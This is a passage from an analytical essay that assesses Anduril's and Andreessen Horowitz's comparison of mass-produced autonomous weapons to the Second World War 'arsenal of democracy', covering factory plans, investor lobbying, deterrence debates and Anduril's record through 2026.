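1. Anduril made the airframe from carbon fiber instead of aluminum.
2. It chose a well-known commercial engine that needs no military parts, servicing or handling restrictions.
3. It designed simpler landing gear than military aircraft normally have.
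4. It joined the parts with mechanical fasteners instead of complex bonding, so workers need no special tools or training.

He compared the result to store-bought furniture that the customer puts together at home.

Brose did not explain how software made these choices possible. A piloted aircraft could also have a commercial engine or simpler landing gear. The most plausible connection is that Fury has no pilot, so it needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and the Air Force can accept a higher chance of losing it. Engineers can therefore settle for parts that are good enough. Brose also gave no labor hours or price for Fury, so readers cannot tell from his testimony how much the four choices save.

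Such weapons also may not stay cheap as they get bigger. Most of the inexpensive drones that have proven effective in Ukraine are small and short-ranged. Brose acknowledged that a war over the Pacific would require more range, payload and ability to survive. Each of these adds cost. Anduril's case depends on keeping that added cost well below the price of an exquisite system.

Anduril proposed to build all its products in a factory called Arsenal-1, with about 5 million square feet of space and more than 1,500 workers. Most weapons plants serve one program, but Arsenal-1 would use the same tools for every product, and engineers would redesign products to suit the factory. Managers could then move people and machines to whichever weapon the military needed most. Brose promised tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year.

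That total excluded "energetics," the explosives and propellants that need separate facilities. A missile is useless without them, so the factory could solve only part of the shortage Brose described. Anduril was separately expanding its rocket-motor production in Mississippi. The company said it would eventually put hundreds of millions of dollars into Arsenal-1. It expected the American and allied governments to invest in later factories, which makes the plan more like the mobilization of the 1940s than Schimpf's testimony suggested.

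Axios (2024) reported that competitors were skeptical that Anduril could transform weapons production. Established weapons companies also sometimes invest before they have an order. Boeing, for example, had put about $1.8 billion into a combat-aircraft plant in St. Louis, according to The War Zone's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril*. Anduril's plan for one adaptable factory was more unusual.

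### American Dynamism

a16z was investing in defense before it had a name for the practice. When it first backed Anduril in 2019, its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in *Anduril* (2019) that other countries were racing to put AI and other new technology to military use, in some cases faster than the United States. He praised Anduril for paying for its own research instead of relying on cost-plus contracts.

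Katherine Boyle's founding essay for the practice, *Building American Dynamism* (2022), makes a much more general argument. Boyle, a partner at the firm, defined American dynamism as the recognition that problems "from national security and public safety to housing and education" need new solutions from people who build companies. She argued that government had lost public trust and struggled to attract talented people, while technology companies had kept growing and were already taking over some of its work. Anduril appears once, in a list of defense companies.

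As her main evidence that investors allocate money better, Boyle compared the roughly $1 trillion that had gone to American venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion that had gone to the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan over the same period. She wrote that "the outcomes are different due to incentives, not investment."

The comparison doesn't establish this. Venture investors choose companies that might make a profit and can write off the ones that fail. An army in Afghanistan has a different job, and nobody knows how well venture capitalists would have done it. Boyle's examples of success also include Moderna's vaccine, which the federal government helped fund. She has a stronger point when she says investors have more at stake personally than officials do if a project fails.

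The essay mentions China once, as a country that effectively requires public service in its technology sector. Boyle does not use Roosevelt's phrase "arsenal of democracy", discuss wartime mobilization or mention AI. She refers to the war effort only in passing, when she mentions the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

Boyle came closer to Anduril's argument later that year in Noahpinion's interview *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*. She criticized the mergers of the 1990s, recommended a book by Brose and said the Pentagon should "pick some big winners" and give them production contracts. The interviewer brought up American weapons development before the Second World War, but Boyle did not discuss the comparison. She said that procurement officers needed a different culture and that her firm was not lobbying for policy changes.

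In *How to Win the Fight for America* (2023), an extract from her November 2023 speech that a16z republished, Boyle argued that the invasion of Ukraine had made defense technology urgent and called technology "the backbone" of civilized order. The extract does not use Roosevelt's phrase or mention AI. In March 2024, she moderated a conversation between two members of Congress with AI and China on the agenda, published as *The China Threat* (2024).

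### The campaign to change the rules

By September 2025 a16z was openly campaigning for new law. In *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (2025), Boyle and her colleagues David Ulevitch and Matt Cronin asked Congress to put five reforms into that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law:

- The Pentagon should buy commercial products first.
- Officials should manage money across a portfolio of projects, so they can drop one and fund another. This fills the gap that Acquisition Talk had noticed in Anduril's list.
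- Rules on past performance should stop favoring companies just because they have held contracts before.
- More companies should qualify as "nontraditional" contractors, which face fewer regulations. a16z argued that the existing definition shut out startups just as they began to grow.
- Procurement staff should have incentives to take sensible risks.

The case for these reforms closely follows Anduril's. The three partners warned that some key munitions would run out within a week, that China was preparing to be able to invade Taiwan as early as 2027, and that "production is deterrence." They blamed "Soviet-style central planning" in the Pentagon and said their proposals would restore an acquisition system that had helped win the Second World War.

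By 2025, Boyle had put her name to a wartime comparison, though without Roosevelt's phrase. The comparison is looser than Schimpf's, which acknowledged that the 1940s involved central direction. The a16z partners wrote that free markets "always outperform central planning," yet they claimed the wartime system as a precedent for their reforms, even though Washington had rationed metals and paid for most of the new factories. Their campaign page links to Brose's testimony and a talk by Schimpf, and one of its summaries credits wartime breakthroughs to "venture-backed models."

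Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 statements emphasize AI and competition with China. In January, co-founder Ben Horowitz announced more than $15 billion in new funds, including $1.176 billion for American Dynamism. He wrote in *Why Are We Here?* (2026) that America faced intense competition from China and had to win in AI and cryptocurrency and apply them to defense and other fields. In *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026), the firm said that China led in 57 of 64 critical technologies, but didn't explain how it measured a lead. It credited AI, autonomy and new ways of contracting with helping startups win major government programs in under five years, and praised Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory for the jobs it would bring to Ohio.

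### a16z's financial stake

a16z profits if Anduril grows, and it has invested repeatedly. After its first investment in 2019, it led a $200 million round in July 2020 that valued the company at about $1.9 billion, according to Fortune (2020). On May 13, 2026, it and Thrive Capital jointly led a $5 billion round at a valuation of $61 billion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Boyle's own connection is older than her job at a16z. At her previous firm, General Catalyst, she invested in Anduril's first round, according to a biography from StepStone Group.

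By October 2026, a sale of employees' shares valued Anduril at $90 billion, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). That is about 47 times the 2020 valuation, though early investors' shares will have risen by less because the company has since issued new shares. Anduril's announcement of the May round, carried in DFJ Growth's *Anduril Raises $5B Series H Funding Round*, lists a16z as a lead investor but does not give the size of its stake.

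## Where the comparison fits and where it fails

Anduril and its investors want the government to buy autonomous weapons in very large numbers, and they point to the 1940s as proof that American industry can make them. The comparison fits some parts of the wartime system better than others. For example, companies new to weapons built them in huge quantities, but often in factories the government had paid for.

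### Startups and carmakers

Roosevelt appealed to manufacturers that already had managers, machines and trained workers. General Motors and Ford could move experienced production engineers onto war work, while a startup has to hire them. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company has a little over 8,000 employees and has doubled its headcount annually for the past few years.

The best reply comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, argued that the old arsenal was strong because its companies also sold to civilians. Chrysler made cars and missiles, and General Mills made cereal and artillery. Pontiac had no anti-aircraft guns to sell when the Second World War came, but it became the leading manufacturer of the 20 mm Oerlikon gun and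 sharply cut the time needed to make each one. On this view, the carmakers were newcomers to weapons in 1940, and today's established weapons companies differ from the old arsenal because they depend so heavily on the Pentagon.

Sankar says that defense specialists received 6 percent of defense spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. His data start in 1977 and cover only major weapon systems, so they offer little evidence about the 1940s. They also include a middle category of aerospace and defense companies, so firms like Chrysler did not receive all of the other 94 percent.

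His argument also helps Anduril less than it seems to. Sankar wants the country to demand that its prime contractors have commercial businesses, and Anduril would struggle to meet that demand because it is a defense specialist too. Schimpf told employees in February 2026 that "we have just outrageously concentrated business."

A closer parallel for Anduril is the prewar aircraft industry, whose small companies had designs and engineers before the big orders arrived and then grew very fast. This precedent is encouraging for a company of Anduril's size, but it doesn't show that outsiders beat incumbents, because the aircraft companies were the incumbents in their industry.

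### Who pays for the factories

Anduril builds factories with investors' money before it has all the orders to fill them. In 1940 few companies would take that risk, so the Defense Plant Corporation took it for them. Anduril had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 and projected $4.3 billion for 2026, but Garfinkle reports that it is far from profitable and that its factories could take decades to pay off.

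This is an advantage for taxpayers, but it is unclear whether private investors could pay for a whole mobilization. Washington spent more than $17 billion on war plants, which would be well over $200 billion today, while Anduril's funding round of May 2026 raised $5 billion.

Anduril also takes public money. JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation, gave it a $310 million grant in 2025, according to *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026). That equals nearly a third of the $1 billion cost of Arsenal-1, the company's Ohio factory. In January 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anduril $14.3 million to expand rocket-motor production in Mississippi. It made the award under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government fund suppliers it needs.

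Public money plays a larger part in Arsenal-2, a shipyard that Anduril announced on October 6, 2026. The yard, at Sparrows Point near Baltimore, would make parts for the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines. Anduril plans to invest $3.7 billion. Maryland and Baltimore County have committed to match up to 13 percent of that, about $481 million, if local legislators approve the money. President Trump said that taxpayers would receive "a 40% stake in the new shipyard," according to gCaptain's *New Maryland Defense Shipyard Gets $6.6 Billion Commitment and Trump Visit* (2026), but he did not say how. If taxpayers receive that stake, the public will own much of a war plant that a private company runs, which is closer to the Defense Plant Corporation than to the market principles that Schimpf recommended to Congress in 2023.

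The two arrangements divide the risk differently. Under the wartime lease, the government was left with the factory if orders stopped. At Arsenal-2, the Navy will pay up to $2.9 billion depending on what Anduril produces, and the company says it bears most of the execution risk, according to Gomes and Tiwary (2026), in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*. Brose, now Anduril's president, described the contract as "the government buying the results." Bethlehem Steel, whose chief refused to take this kind of risk during the mobilization, once owned the Sparrows Point site, according to Schuler (2026), in *Anduril to Build Massive Maryland Shipyard for Virginia-Class Submarine Components*.

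### Converting civilian factories

Anduril says that Ford repurposed its production lines at Willow Run to make bombers, but the plant was new and had no lines to repurpose. Ford brought its engineers and its way of organizing an assembly line from its car business. If Willow Run is the model, a country that wants mass-produced weapons should expect to build new factories and then wait two or three years for full output.

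Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told a more careful version of the story in a 2026 lecture at West Point, covered in Defence Connect's *Stop building the Batmobile*. He called the account of car factories turned into tank factories "partially true" and said the important step was designing tanks that suited the steel, presses and fasteners of a car plant. Liberty ships, with their simple standard design, fit this explanation well.

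The B-24 does not fit Luckey's claim that the mass-produced bombers were not the ones designed before the country rearmed. Consolidated's first B-24 flew on December 29, 1939, exactly a year before Roosevelt's broadcast. Luckey has also said, in a podcast quoted in Defence Connect's *Insight*, that most wartime manufacturing came from "taking over old factories." That may be true of guns and vehicles, but it looks wrong for finished aircraft, given how many came from the aircraft companies and from new plants like Willow Run.

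Luckey's proposal follows from his version of the history. *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) covers an interview in which he said, "We need to design missiles that can be made in car factories," and called for aircraft that tractor factories could build. At West Point he said he would like to test any weapon meant to deter China in large numbers. The weapon's designers would have to go to a Ford, General Motors, John Deere or Caterpillar factory, train the workers in a week and start producing it.

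A week looks optimistic compared with the three years Ford took with the B-24, although a missile is much easier to build than a four-engined bomber. Explosives and rocket propellant would still need their own plants. Making parts is a more modest goal. Williams (2026) reports in *Your Local Ford Or GM Factory Could Soon Be Making Missile Parts* that the government was already discussing missile parts with large carmakers by July 2026.

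Even if car plants can make these weapons, as the proposal holds, Anduril probably still needs Arsenal-1, its own $1 billion factory, because carmakers are busy making cars until a war starts and somebody has to work out the production process first. Cushman visited the company in March 2026, and *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* reports that it had laid out its combat-jet line with equipment that workers could easily move, so that it could double the line or put another product beside it. Teaching Ford to build the same jet would be much harder than expanding Anduril's own line.

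China is the bigger problem for any argument that relies on converting civilian industry to war production. Sankar writes that America was the best at mass production in the Second World War and that its adversary is the best now. By his figures, five large Chinese weapons makers get an average of 27 percent of their revenue from defense, compared with 73 percent for five American ones. In that respect, the Chinese companies look more like the General Motors of 1940. Luckey, in Defence Connect's *Top takeaways*, says that China would turn whole civilian industries over to war. He also says it has 350 times America's shipbuilding capacity, well above the estimate of more than 200 times that Brose used.

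Anduril's best answer is that the United States does not have to match China ship for ship. It needs enough cheap missiles and drones to defeat an invasion fleet, and it has allies with factories. Luckey would accept, as "a consolation prize," weapons that only Japanese car workers could build. This is plausible for a short war around Taiwan, but in a long war China could replace its losses faster, and the experience of the 1940s gives little reason to think the United States could overcome that disadvantage.

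### Arming others and deterring a war

Roosevelt wanted to supply countries that were already fighting, whereas Anduril mainly wants to prevent a war. Luckey comes closest to Roosevelt when he says that the United States should stop being the world's police and become "the world gun store," a line he discussed in an interview with the Hoover Institution. Anduril already sells to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. But in the Second World War, Britain could receive American weapons by sea for years after the fighting began, while China could blockade Taiwan, so much of Taiwan's weaponry would have to arrive before a war.

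Factories should deter an attacker who expects a long war, but they matter much less to one who expects to win in a month. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that American industry could outproduce theirs, and they attacked anyway, hoping to settle the war before that advantage mattered. This is a problem for Sankar, who told senators that "the flow of mass production is the deterrent" and that the stockpile is not. The war in Ukraine gives him some support, since he says ten weeks of fighting there consumed ten years of production.

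Building the arsenal in advance may also provoke China. Its planners could see tens of thousands of new missiles as preparation for an attack and order more of their own, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. Low prices could make the race worse, because more countries could afford to join it.

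People who favor deterrence reply that China is already arming. Sankar points to Xi Jinping's instruction that the Chinese military be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade, and to the large transport ships that Chinese shipyards are building. If he is right, American restraint would not stop the buildup and would make an invasion easier. The reply seems persuasive for short-range weapons that are mostly useful against an invasion fleet. It is weaker for long-range missiles that could strike the Chinese mainland, because they would give China more reason to fear a first strike.

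### Investors and influence

Other critics worry about who profits from the argument. In August 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that lists Donald Trump Jr. as a partner. Raskin said the firm had "an uncanny ability" to find companies that were about to benefit from the administration's money or policies. The firm had invested $50 million in Anduril in 2025, according to ABC News' *New shipyard announced amid earlier Democratic concerns about potential conflicts of interest* (2026).

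The firm's lawyers answered that "political association is not a substitute for evidence," and a spokesperson said Trump Jr. has no power over its investments. The Pentagon said investors and political connections play no role in its funding decisions. The allegation looks weak for Anduril, because the stake is well under 1 percent of the company and Anduril has won substantial contracts under both parties.

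Luckey's position is harder to dismiss. In the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields, which Luckey leads with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. According to Terrill, Hegseth said the project was not about new strategies or policies. But its leaders are supposed to identify the capabilities the military must master, and Luckey's company sells some of those they might choose.

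Roosevelt did something similar when he brought in Knudsen from General Motors, which became the largest contractor. He needed people who understood factories, and Hegseth could make the same argument about Luckey. But the government in the 1940s could also take back excessive profits. Neither Anduril's 2022 recommendations nor a16z's five reforms from 2025 include anything like that.

### Anduril's record to late 2026

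The largest figure attached to Anduril's business, $20 billion, is the ceiling on an expanded ten-year agreement that the US Army signed in March 2026. To reach it, the Army would have to spend an average of $2 billion a year, nearly as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025. By comparison, the company's contract to build armed Bolt drones for the Marine Corps is worth $23.9 million.

Anduril has gone furthest with Fury, its uncrewed jet. In June 2026, months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded production contracts for such aircraft to both Anduril and General Atomics (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The Air Force wants roughly 1,000 of them in total and has requested close to $1 billion to start buying (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). Congress still has to provide the money, and Anduril can't count on all 1,000 aircraft.

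The Air Force also gave separate contracts for the autonomy software to six vendors and plans to pick a primary vendor by summer 2027. This is the kind of competition Anduril called for in 2022. It also means another company's software could fly Anduril's jets.

*First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Anduril planned to start production at Arsenal-1 in July 2026 but began in March, and that the first Ohio-built Fury came off the line on July 27. Anduril says the line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Even if Anduril reaches that capacity, Arsenal-1 will need to build enormous numbers of smaller weapons to meet Brose's promise of tens of thousands of systems a year. It is too early to call the factory a failure on these grounds,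 since Willow Run also started slowly.

The 2026 war with Iran gave Anduril new evidence of a munitions shortage. Schimpf told Garfinkle that the United States had used about 30 percent of its Tomahawk cruise missiles and had fired "a decade of production in about three days." At that rate, the military would be using weapons about 1,200 times as fast as factories made them. Schimpf's figures are round numbers from a seller, and the production figure isn't tied to specific weapons. They support Anduril's claim of a shortage more than its proposed solution. Anduril's own contribution to the war was air defense systems, which the military deployed alongside those of established weapons companies.

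Anduril proposes to ease the missile shortage with Barracuda, a cheaper long-range missile. In July 2026 the Pentagon signed a framework agreement to expand production of the Barracuda-500 version, according to *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (Singsit, 2026). The agreement is a plan for expansion, so it should not be counted as missiles delivered.

Arsenal-2 is also still a plan, due to open in 2030. Anduril would supply the two established submarine builders, Electric Boat and Newport News, and says it will not build whole submarines. Those yards have been building 1.1 to 1.4 Virginia-class boats a year, although Congress has generally funded two. According to Schuler, an administration official said the new yard could eventually add 9 million labor hours a year, about 15 percent more capacity for the program.

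Nuclear submarines are among the most exquisite weapons, so the project does little to test Anduril's case for cheap autonomous systems. It does resemble the government's first plan for Ford, which was to have the company supply bomber parts.

Anduril's weapons have also had trouble in combat. Its Altius drones, which it sent to Ukraine in large numbers, reportedly crashed, missed targets or struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Garfinkle reports similar problems with other Anduril drones, including Ghost. Anduril says Ukraine still uses Altius. Schimpf conceded that Altius did not suit Ukraine, because Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft and Ukraine needed cheap drones that soldiers could launch from the ground. He added that the F-35 fighter and new aircraft carriers have also had serious problems.

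Schimpf's explanation covers the price and the launch method but not the jamming, which American forces would also face in a war with China. Fury did better in a live-fire test in July 2026, when it carried out a strike beyond the line of sight with an air-to-air missile. But the missile was inert and the target was simulated, so we can learn little from the test about how the aircraft would perform against an enemy trying to jam it or shoot it down.
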